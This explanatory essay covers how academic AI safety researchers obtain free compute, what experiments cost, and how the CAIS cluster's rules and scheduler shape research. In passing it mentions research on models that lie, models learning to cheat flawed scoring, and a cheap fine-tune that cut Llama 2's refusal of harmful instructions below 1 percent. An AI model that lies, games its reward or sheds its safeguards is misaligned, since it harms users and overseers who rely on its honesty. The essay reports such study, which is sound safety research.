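# Free shared computing for academic AI safety research, and how it affects which questions get studied

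## AI safety experiments and who has the computing power to run them

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, whether through misuse, error or behaviour that their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Some of this research is conceptual and needs almost no computing power, but much of it involves experiments in which researchers run or train an AI model and measure what it does. These experiments require computing power (compute), and university groups own very little of it compared with the companies that build the leading models. Charities, governments and AI developers therefore give academic safety researchers free time on shared machines, credits for cloud services, or access to models. Each provider decides who may apply and what they may run.

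### What the experiments involve

These models are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code. Each is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the process that sets these numbers.

In the simplest safety experiments, researchers give a finished model inputs and record its outputs, without seeing its internal computations. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US charity that runs a computing cluster for safety researchers, lists a lie detector of this kind among its projects. After a suspected lie, researchers ask the model a fixed set of unrelated questions and judge from the answers whether it lied. Interpretability researchers need access to a model's weights because they try to explain its behaviour from its internal computations. Other researchers change a model's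 training and compare the result with the unaltered version. In another project on the CAIS list, researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 a little further, on a budget of a few hundred dollars, and cut the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1 percent.

Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. The A100, H100 and GH200 are successive GPUs from NVIDIA, the largest supplier. Shared GPU time is usually measured in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one GPU in use for one hour. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated in *$100K or 100 Days* that four A100s would need 18 days, or 1,728 GPU-hours, to train Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters.

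Researchers use those GPU hours for different stages of work. Pretraining, the first stage, needs the most computing, because the model learns from a very large body of text. Midtraining is further training on selected data, after most of pretraining and before developers train the model to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset to change its behaviour. Inference is running a model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. Most published work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt, does not focus on pretraining. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted foundation model papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 48.7 percent were about inference, 36.1 percent were about adaptation after pretraining, and 13.3 percent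 were about pretraining itself. The pretraining papers were the only group that used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

Researchers also need access to the model itself. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Other models stay on the developer's machines, and outsiders send requests through an application programming interface (API). API credits are prepaid use of such a service and give no access to the model's internals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, API access was the most common form of release for notable models in 2025, at 45 of 95.

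### Why safety researchers want large models

CAIS justifies its cluster by arguing that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which are expensive and cumbersome to run. Presumably this is because only sufficiently capable models can show some behaviours. A model that cannot write working code cannot hide a flaw in it, and a model that loses track of a task after three steps provides no evidence on whether models pursue long plans. An experimenter who tests only weak models will find such behaviours absent and learn nothing about whether stronger models show them.

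Safety results matter in practice when they lead a developer to change something. A developer about to train a very large model can reasonably ask whether a safeguard that worked on a tiny one will still work. A result from a model closer in size and capability to the product is harder to dismiss. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much developers actually discount results from small models.

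Not every safety question needs large-scale computing. The Llama 2 experiment cost about as much as a cheap laptop and raised a serious problem for any developer that lets outsiders fine-tune its models. It was possible because Meta had released the weights. When people in these discussions call a model too "large" for academics to study, they may mean that researchers lack the GPUs to run or train it, or that the developer hasn't released it, in which case more GPUs wouldn't help.

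### Who holds the chips

Nearly all the leading models now come from companies. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, industry alone produced 87, or 91.6 percent. Collaborations between industry and academia produced five, other organisations two, and academia alone one. These counts come from a list that Epoch AI, a research organisation, curates by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census, and a count of models is in any case only a rough guide to who owns processors. The direction over time is hard to dispute, though. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, looked at the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their day. Academic laboratories made about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent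 in the first years of the 2020s. The same researchers compared the hardware in papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and found that groups with industry authors reported equipment five times as powerful as everyone else's. (They also found that academic-only teams write a smaller share of the papers on compute-heavy topics.)

The commonly cited figure for how much computing power an individual academic can use comes from a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University. They circulated a questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions replied. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with better access could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Cloud services made little difference, since 85 percent of respondents had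 no budget for them. Price explains much of this, because an eight-GPU A100 machine cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Between 70 and 80 percent of survey respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57 percent used them for analysing models. Only 17 percent did any pretraining, all of it on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU, and 41 percent could not spread a job over several machines, which limited the size of model they could handle. Resources varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop gaming cards in one computer, while a respondent in Switzerland was looking forward to a national system with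 10,000 H100s.

The survey's fifty respondents chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence about academia as a whole. People who answer a questionnaire about scarce GPUs are probably those who feel the scarcity, and about 60 percent of the respondents were PhD students, who may not know what their department could obtain if a professor asked. They were AI researchers in general, with no special link to safety. The hardware findings are also dated, since only a tenth of respondents had access to an H100, then the newest generation. The survey is best treated as describing early 2024, although *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited it in November 2026 as the measure of academic access.

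Later studies using other methods reached the same number. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers and found that one to four GPUs was the most common range in every year. Among accepted papers the median was four, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9 percent used one or two and 11.7 percent used nine or more. The median set-up had a theoretical peak of 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, the latter almost exactly what four A100s provide. The typical research group's theoretical peak speed therefore rose about fourteenfold in five years, but the group still did not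 have a large cluster.

These papers record the computing power people used, not what they could have used, and the samples include industry authors. They also undercount that use. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' recollections, 46.4 percent of the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments that never reached the final version.

GPUs are also unevenly distributed, which medians don't show. In an earlier questionnaire, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62 percent of the 229 people who answered the hardware question had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to 85.6 percent of the GPUs reported. That sample included industry respondents, but GPUs are scarce in universities too. Australian institutions had on average 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users of their research computing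 systems in 2024, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Some of those GPUs belong to particular research groups.

There is direct evidence against assuming that compute is what holds researchers back. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that they were not mainly constrained by compute. More of them named talent than compute as the limiting factor when choosing projects, and more had rejected projects for lack of data than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers differed little. *Resource Democratization*, a peer-reviewed 2024 paper from the same centre, reported much the same from over 500 participants. These samples are far larger than Khandelwal's fifty, so anyone who argues that GPUs are the bottleneck has to explain the results.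 One possible explanation is that researchers adapt to the compute they have. Someone who has always had four GPUs learns to think of projects that fit on four GPUs, and will then truthfully report that compute rarely stops a project. If that is right, a survey of obstacles cannot detect the effect, because it happens before researchers have a project in mind. But this is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

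### Safety teams inside the AI companies

Large AI developers employ their own safety researchers, who use the company's chips and can study models it has not released. They have to compete for those chips with colleagues who train new models and with paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". This means that a GPU-hour used for a safety experiment could have been used for something else.

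In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, meaning getting systems that are far more capable than people to act as their developers intend. It created a team called Superalignment to do the work, but disbanded it less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge, that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, and that the team's total budget never came near 20 percent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, gives a lower and more exact figure of 1 to 2 percent, but this is second-hand and deserves less weight.

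The pledge's wording makes any percentage hard to interpret. "Secured to date" ties the amount to what OpenAI had in mid-2023, but world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If OpenAI's compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 6 percent of its total a year later and under 2 percent after two years. The pledge also did not specify how much was due in any given year. These ambiguities do not explain the refused requests, which are the more telling part of Fortune's account, but they would have made the promise hard for outsiders to check even with good data. Gan adds that safety research can itself advance a model's capabilities, so someone has to decide which jobs count as safety.

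### Four ways in for outsiders

University researchers normally start with the computers available locally. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes American academics using workstations and small clusters that individual professors pay for out of their grants, or larger systems on which users draw on an allocation of hours. On the larger systems, a scheduler, most often SLURM, sets the order in which jobs run. When these resources are too small, researchers have four main ways to get more computing power without paying for it.

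1. A charity's cluster. CAIS runs 256 A100s for safety research and employs a team to help users. As of September 2025 it accepted new outside applications only from researchers who already held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.
2. A national supercomputer. Governments pay for these machines and scientists in every field apply for time on them. In the United States the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, by the count of Allen and Taufer. They add that universities in the country's top research tier accounted for about 71 percent of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023.
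3. A compute grant, meaning an award of GPU-hours, cloud credits or model access in place of money or alongside it. The award goes to a principal investigator, the senior researcher who answers for its use. This route can lead into another one, as the arrangement between Schmidt Sciences and CAIS shows.
4. A developer's credits. The company lets researchers use its models through the API at no charge, and keeps the weights.

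Some developers have begun to give selected outsiders more access to their models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. API credits do not provide access to these materials. But OpenAI picked the four organisations, and a university group cannot simply apply to join them.

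The routes are poor substitutes for one another. API credits don't let a researcher trace the computations inside a model, and having A100s doesn't give anyone access to the newest closed model. A group that wants to pretrain its own models needs many GPUs at once for weeks, which few providers are set up to give. If researchers choose a question first and then look for a suitable route, free compute only speeds up work they already wanted to do. If they instead choose a question to match what is on offer, whoever designs the offer helps decide which safety questions get studied. How much, if at all, does the form of access change what researchers study?

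## What a safety experiment costs in computing time

Free GPU time is only useful to a researcher if there is enough of it for the experiment. Researchers can estimate the amount in advance, because the cost of training a language model roughly follows a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one.

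The 6 is the number of training operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the GPU performs two operations, multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total. In the backward pass, the GPU calculates how the error in the prediction depended on each layer's inputs and on its parameters. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, or about 2 × N operations per token.

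For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 500 billion, or about 2.1 × 10²² operations. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second and an A100 about 312 trillion. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Assuming 40 percent of peak, the run takes roughly 14,500 H100-hours or 46,000 A100-hours. The H100 figure rises to 19,400 hours at 30 percent and falls to 11,600 at 50 percent. Four A100s, about as many GPUs as a typical academic can use, would need some 480 days at 40 percent.

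### The rule against a real training run

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of this size to test whether text about AI systems affects how a model later behaves. Each model went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining on a cluster of 256 GH200s, which combine an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor. Each GPU sustained about 449 trillion operations per second, or 45 percent of the H100's peak. (The paper gives 57 percent, but that is a share of the highest speed GPUs reach in practice.)

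At that speed, training on 550 billion tokens would take about 14,100 GPU-hours by the rule. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 for a complete run, including the later training that turns the model into an assistant. That later training explains little of the gap, because its largest stage needs only about 100 GPU-hours by the same rule. The rule also omits most of the computation for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Midtraining raised that length from 2,048 tokens to 16,384, but for a model of this shape the omission comes to 13 percent at most. The rest presumably went on tests, saved checkpoints and interruptions, and 20,000 is a round number. An estimate from the formula alone probably needs about 40 percent added.

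### Experiments that need less

Published figures on computing time for other kinds of safety experiment are hard to find. Only 16.5 percent of the foundation model papers that Hao and colleagues examined give the number of GPUs used, so readers usually have to work out the computing time from the experimental set-up.

Researchers can query a model through an API without having their own GPUs. Tice and colleagues tested their models on 4,174 multiple-choice scenarios, each in eight formats, for a total of about 33,000 queries. At roughly 250 tokens per query, the test uses about 8 million tokens. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report on the AI chip market, SemiAnalysis says it was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI models. At that price, the test would cost about $40. Long tasks cost much more. If each attempt uses a million tokens, running 200 tasks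 five times each would cost $5,000.

Generating training data can also be expensive. Tice and colleagues produced about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents. At $5 per million tokens, this would have cost $55,000, more than they estimated for training a model. They kept the cost down by using open-weight models and cheaper models from developers.

Interpretability researchers often record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. This takes only a forward pass. An H100 at 40 percent of peak could put the same 8 million tokens through a 6.9-billion-parameter model in about five minutes. Storage is more of a problem. The GPU needs only ten hours to compute the activations for a billion tokens, but they fill about 260 terabytes, because the model has 32 layers and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers can avoid most of this storage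 by saving the activations from just a few layers.

Fine-tuning takes from a few GPU-hours to a few hundred. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, which needs about 100 GPU-hours by the rule. They then trained each model to prefer the better of two answers, which took five hours on six B200s, NVIDIA GPUs one generation newer than the H100. Many safety experiments use far less data. The Llama 2 experiment had a budget of a few hundred dollars.

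### Loading a large model

A group can have plenty of GPU-hours and still be unable to load the model it wants to study, because the weights have to fit in the GPUs' memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes 13.8 GB, which fits on a good desktop graphics card.

Kimi K2.5 is much larger, with about 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its weights for download in January 2026, and SemiAnalysis names it among the open models that helped drive up demand for GPUs. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 GB. A node (one server in a cluster) usually holds eight GPUs, which have 640 GB of memory in total if each has 80 GB. The model therefore needs at least two such nodes with a fast connection, before counting the memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot distributes most of the weights in a format that uses half a byte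 each, which reduces the total to roughly 600 GB. That just fits on one node but leaves little memory for working with the model. A node of eight B200s, with about 183 GB each, holds even the one-byte version comfortably.

Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the training rule. Each token therefore requires less than five times as much arithmetic as in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the GPUs still have to hold all trillion parameters, because different tokens use different parameters.

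Training needs even more memory, because the GPUs must store a correction for every parameter and running averages of past corrections as well as the weights. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter in total. That is 110 GB for the smaller model, which software can spread over several GPUs, and 16,000 GB for a model with a trillion parameters, which would fill 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. Researchers can avoid most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, called adapters.

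Newer chips are easing the memory problem only slowly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, a new GPU is about eleven times as fast as one from five years earlier but has less than three times the memory.

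Reinforcement learning on a large open model needs a lot of memory and many GPU-hours. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an experiment on Kimi K2.5 uses 500,000 attempts of 4,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens. Generating each token takes 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes 6, for a total of about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. Generation uses GPUs inefficiently because the model produces one token at a time. If the GPUs average 10 percent of their peak speed over the whole run, it takes about 1,400 H100-hours. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

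Developers' training runs are far larger. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning and related training behind R1, its 2025 open-weight reasoning model. That is seven times what Tice and colleagues needed to train a small model from scratch, so pretraining does not always take the most computing time.

### Comparison runs and repeats

One trained model is seldom enough to answer a question, because the researcher needs something to compare it with. Tice and colleagues compared four main variants: one trained on ordinary text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two with added documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. At 20,000 GPU-hours each, the four would take 80,000 GPU-hours, but the team saved most of one run by using a suitable baseline that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had already pretrained for *Deep Ignorance*.

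Repeating training runs multiplies the total computing time again. Two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the text are partly random. Researchers measure this variation by repeating a run with different random seeds. Tice and colleagues did not do this, citing cost. They varied the wording of their test questions, but this measures how much the answers depend on phrasing, not how much training runs differ. Without repeated runs, they could not tell how much of a 2 to 4 point drop on general ability tests was due to chance.

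Three seeds for each of four variants would take 240,000 GPU-hours, not counting trial runs and failures. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long provide about 11,800 GPU-hours, which is not enough for even one of the twelve runs.

### GPU prices in 2026

GPU rental prices fell for two years and then rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.82 in January 2026. One-year contracts, which are cheaper, fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. By then on-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, had sold out. Even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had none left.

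GPU rents continued to rise. Since January, they had risen 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, the GPU most common in foundation model papers, cost more than at the start of the year. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

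There is no single market price, however. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, checked price lists on 10 October and found $3.99 at two smaller providers, Lambda and Runpod, and $5.97 for capacity booked in advance from Amazon. S&P Global Energy, which launched its own daily GPU price assessments late in 2026, says prices are hard to compare because they cover different GPU generations, providers, types of service and contracts.

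The choice of price changes the cost of a 20,000-hour training run almost threefold:

| Way of renting an H100 | Price per hour | Cost of 20,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $47,000 |
| Transaction index, mid-October | $2.74 | $55,000 |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $71,000 |
| Nebius, on demand, from 1 October | $4.50 | $90,000 |
| Amazon, booked in advance, October | $5.97 | $119,000 |
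| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 | $138,000 |

Tice and colleagues put the cost of a model at $35,000, assuming $1.75 per GPU-hour. That was close to the one-year contract price in late 2025, but a group that needs 256 GPUs for three days can't get that price by itself. A one-year contract for 256 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour would cost about $5.3 million. The group has to pay the short-term price instead, if enough GPUs are available.

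The table below compares the cost of the experiments at the October transaction price of $2.74. The last column shows the cost of four conditions with three repeats each. For the first two rows, this means running the test on twelve models.

| Experiment | GPU-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 12 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 33,000 short questions through an API | none | $40 | $500 |
| Activations for the same questions, 6.9 billion parameters | 0.1 | under $1 | under $5 |
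| Late-stage training on 1 billion tokens, same size | 26 | $70 | $840 |
| Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens, same size | 100 | $280 | $3,400 |
| Midtraining on 50 billion tokens, same size | 1,300 | $3,500 | $42,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5, 2 billion tokens | 1,400 | $3,800 | $46,000 |
| Pretraining from scratch, 6.9 billion parameters | 20,000 | $55,000 | $660,000 |

Only the pretraining row uses a reported total. The API row uses a published token price, and the other rows come from the arithmetic above, without the extra 40 percent.

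Actual pretraining budgets are of the same order as the bottom row. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit that produced *Alignment Pretraining*, had about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Geodesic told potential donors that its bottleneck was staffing, not compute. That fits CSET's finding about talent, but Geodesic was raising money for salaries and already had its GPU time. A group without that compute could well answer differently.

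### Which questions can move to a cheaper experiment

An API is enough for many questions about how a finished model behaves, such as whether it lies under pressure or whether a user can talk it out of a refusal. To test whether a lie can be detected from the model's internal computations, researchers need its weights, but very little GPU time if the model is small. They can use fine-tuning to test how easily someone could remove a safeguard. Reinforcement learning is the natural way to study whether a model learns to cheat when its scoring system is flawed. Researchers pretrain a model from scratch to study what it learns from its original training text, or what it lacks if developers remove some of that text.

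Some of the pretraining questions can be studied with far less computing time. Tice and colleagues also added their documents about well-behaved AI systems in a final stage of just 1 billion tokens, after the rest of pretraining and midtraining. By the rule, this takes about 26 GPU-hours. After the same assistant training, models with the late addition chose the misaligned answer 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for models that had seen such documents throughout. Testing only the late addition would therefore lead to nearly the same conclusion about whether this material helps.

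Researchers can start from an existing model only if they are studying the effect of adding training material. If they want to know how a model would behave had it never seen certain material, they can't start from one that has already trained on it. Studying filtering therefore still requires pretraining from scratch, unless another group has released a suitable filtered model.

Using fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning changes the question in a similar way. A researcher can fine-tune a model on written examples of cheating and study how it behaves afterwards. This is a reasonable way to test detection methods, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would have produced the cheating.

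Shrinking the model saves the most computing time. Training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the computing time, but the small model may not be able to do what the experiment is meant to study. Tice and colleagues trained several weaker models instead of a few stronger ones to compare more kinds of training data. Their models could not use tools or carry out long tasks, so the team could only test how they chose between two described actions. A model that picks the well-behaved option in a one-paragraph scenario may still act differently when it has a long task and real tools.

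When an experiment that uses less computing time can answer the question, researchers can spend the time saved on the missing repeats. The late-stage experiment takes about 160 GPU-hours per model, including assistant training, so the 20,000 GPU-hours of a single pretraining run would be enough for four conditions with about thirty seeds each.

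## The Center for AI Safety cluster: who got in and what they studied

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched its cluster in February 2023 so that safety researchers outside the AI companies could run large experiments without paying for GPUs. The cluster runs in Oracle's cloud. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 32 servers, each with eight 80 GB A100s, for a total of 256 GPUs. A fast network connects the servers, so researchers can spread one job over several of them, which 41 percent of the academics in Khandelwal's survey could not do.

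By November 2023, about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's year-end newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023). Projects seldom need all their GPUs at the same time, so a group on a shared cluster can use 32 GPUs for a day and none for the rest of the week. A typical academic with four GPUs couldn't do that, even though the cluster's 256 GPUs also averaged about four per project. The cluster's A100s were also better than the desktop cards that some academics were using.

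### Getting a project approved

In March 2023, a month after the cluster's launch, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was running an open call for applications and gave weight to applicants' past research. Its usage rules require principal investigators to get staff approval for each project they run on the cluster. An investigator can add up to four collaborators at first, and more with the staff's consent. Everyone on the team has the same priority in the queue, whether professor or doctoral student.

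Approval normally lasts until one of three reviews a year, held in early February, June and October. CAIS scheduled these just after the submission deadlines of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. Applicants can ask for one or two of the four-month periods between reviews. At each review, the investigator has to report on the research or lose access. When the approved time runs out, the team can ask for more, and staff consider both the new proposal and what the team has already produced on the cluster.

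This timetable suits ordinary conference papers. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, almost exactly one review period. A group that wants to train several models from scratch and repeat each run may have no finished work when staff look at its output after eight months. The rules therefore give researchers a reason to prefer questions that produce a paper quickly, although there is no evidence that anyone dropped a slower project because of them.

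People in training programmes and other early-career researchers can usually use only two groups of servers, which CAIS labels "single" and "interactive".

CAIS sets no quota of GPUs or GPU-hours for project teams and rations computing through the queue instead. A team can change its plans or repeat a failed run without applying for more time, but CAIS doesn't promise it any particular amount, which makes a large experiment hard to plan.

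### Which topics are in scope

CAIS restricts the cluster to machine learning safety and can suspend anyone who uses it for something else. It refers applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, now directs CAIS, for guidance on what counts. The paper divides the field into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting hazards), alignment (getting models to pursue the right goals), and systemic safety. Systemic safety covers risks in a model's surroundings and includes using machine learning to defend computer systems. Applicants can propose other topics if they explain how the work would improve safety.

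CAIS says it is particularly keen on the adversarial robustness of language models (their resistance to inputs designed to make them misbehave) and transparency, which overlaps heavily with interpretability.

The most contentious rule excludes work that improves general capabilities. CAIS defines these by example: accuracy on typical tasks, sequential decision making in typical environments, and reasoning on typical problems. The rule also excludes work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. If a group trained a model to reason more carefully about medicine, the model might then give less dangerous advice. Patients would benefit, but the project would be out of scope because the safety improvement came from better reasoning.

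One argument for this exclusion is that AI developers already spend enormous sums on making their models more capable, and will get any safety benefits that follow automatically. Free GPU time from a charity therefore adds more if it goes to work that developers have less commercial reason to do. Another argument is that if more capable models are more dangerous, a safety charity that funds better capabilities brings the danger forward.

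*Safetywashing* (2024), by CAIS researchers and their collaborators, offers some evidence that progress on safety is easy to confuse with progress on general capabilities. It combined each language model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely the models' safety benchmark results followed that score. Most benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, correlated strongly with general capabilities and with training compute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). A researcher who raises a score on such a benchmark may have achieved only what a bigger model would have.

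That finding partly supports the argument by showing that many safety benchmarks are poor evidence of progress specific to safety. But it doesn't show that any particular project raised its safety score by making the model more capable, because a correlation across existing models can't separate the effects of one training method from those of model size.

The main objection to the exclusion is that much alignment work makes models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop it to teach systems goals that nobody can write as a formula. OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters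 to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Whether the CAIS rule would have allowed InstructGPT depends on what the reviewer chooses to measure. The project would pass on a narrow reading of "accuracy on typical tasks", because its main improvement was in following instructions, and human-feedback training made the model slightly worse on some standard tests. A stricter reviewer would call following instructions a general capability, because it lets a model do more for its users.

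A rule against useful side effects could also screen out the safety methods that companies are most likely to use, since developers adopt a method more readily when it improves the product too. And researchers often can't know the side effects when they apply to use the cluster, because finding them is part of the experiment.

The exclusion is easier to defend as a way of setting priorities than as a definition of safety research. A charity with a few hundred GPUs can't support every project, and it makes sense to favour work that developers have less reason to pay for. But a researcher who studies how to train models from human judgements, a central alignment problem, has to guess whether staff will count the result as safety or capability.

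CAIS seems to have applied the rule loosely. It lists most of the cluster's papers by author only, but several of the author lists exactly match those of well-known papers. One is *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which offers a simpler way to train from human preferences without reinforcement learning. Another is *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, which offers a better way to turn text into numbers that a computer can compare and looks like a plain capability improvement. A third is VisualWebArena, a test of how well AI agents complete tasks on websites with images. It measures capabilities without directly improving them, although developers can use such tests to guide their work.

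Staff may have seen a connection to safety in those proposals that isn't apparent from the titles. The rule could still have had its main effect earlier, on researchers who read it and never applied, but nobody has counted them.

### How the queue treats large experiments

The cluster's scheduler, SLURM, ranks waiting jobs by three things: the size of the job, how long it has waited, and how much its group has used compared with other groups. SLURM's name for the third is fair share. One of its standard formulas for it is:

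F = 2^(−U/S)

F is the group's fair-share score, U is its share of recent use, and S is the share it is entitled to. If 50 groups have equal entitlements, S is 2 percent for each. A group that has used 2 percent scores 0.5, while one that has used 8 percent scores about 0.06. SLURM gradually discounts past use, so a heavy user's score recovers with time. CAIS names the three factors in its documentation but gives no formula or weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

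*Running jobs*, a page of the Center for AI Safety's user guide, advises researchers to request the fewest GPUs that will run a job efficiently. A group that requests more than it needs loses priority faster and waits longer for its next job.

Two further rules make large experiments harder to run. SLURM on this cluster gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and it stops any job after 48 hours. Administrators can set SLURM to favour either large or small jobs, so favouring small ones is a policy choice. Both rules help most users. A job that needs 20 servers cannot start until 20 are free at once, so the scheduler may have to leave some idle while others finish. The time limit prevents any job from holding a GPU for more than two days.

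The table shows the calculated effect on different experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. It assumes that A100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed and, optimistically, that adding GPUs causes no loss of efficiency.

| Training run | A100-hours | On 8 GPUs | On 80 GPUs | On 256 GPUs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Late-stage training, 1 billion tokens | 92 | 12 hours | 1 hour | 22 minutes |
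| Fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 370 | 46 hours | 5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Midtraining, 50 billion tokens | 4,600 | 24 days | 2.4 days | 18 hours |
| Pretraining, 500 billion tokens | 46,000 | 240 days | 24 days | 7.5 days |

A team can fine-tune the model on a single server just within the 48-hour limit, but pretraining would take longer than that even on the entire cluster.

Researchers can still pretrain a model under the limit by saving a checkpoint before each job ends and continuing in a new one. The 80-GPU run would take 12 jobs in a row. Each would rank low in the queue because of its size, and each would lower the fair-share score of the next. The wait could easily exceed the running time.

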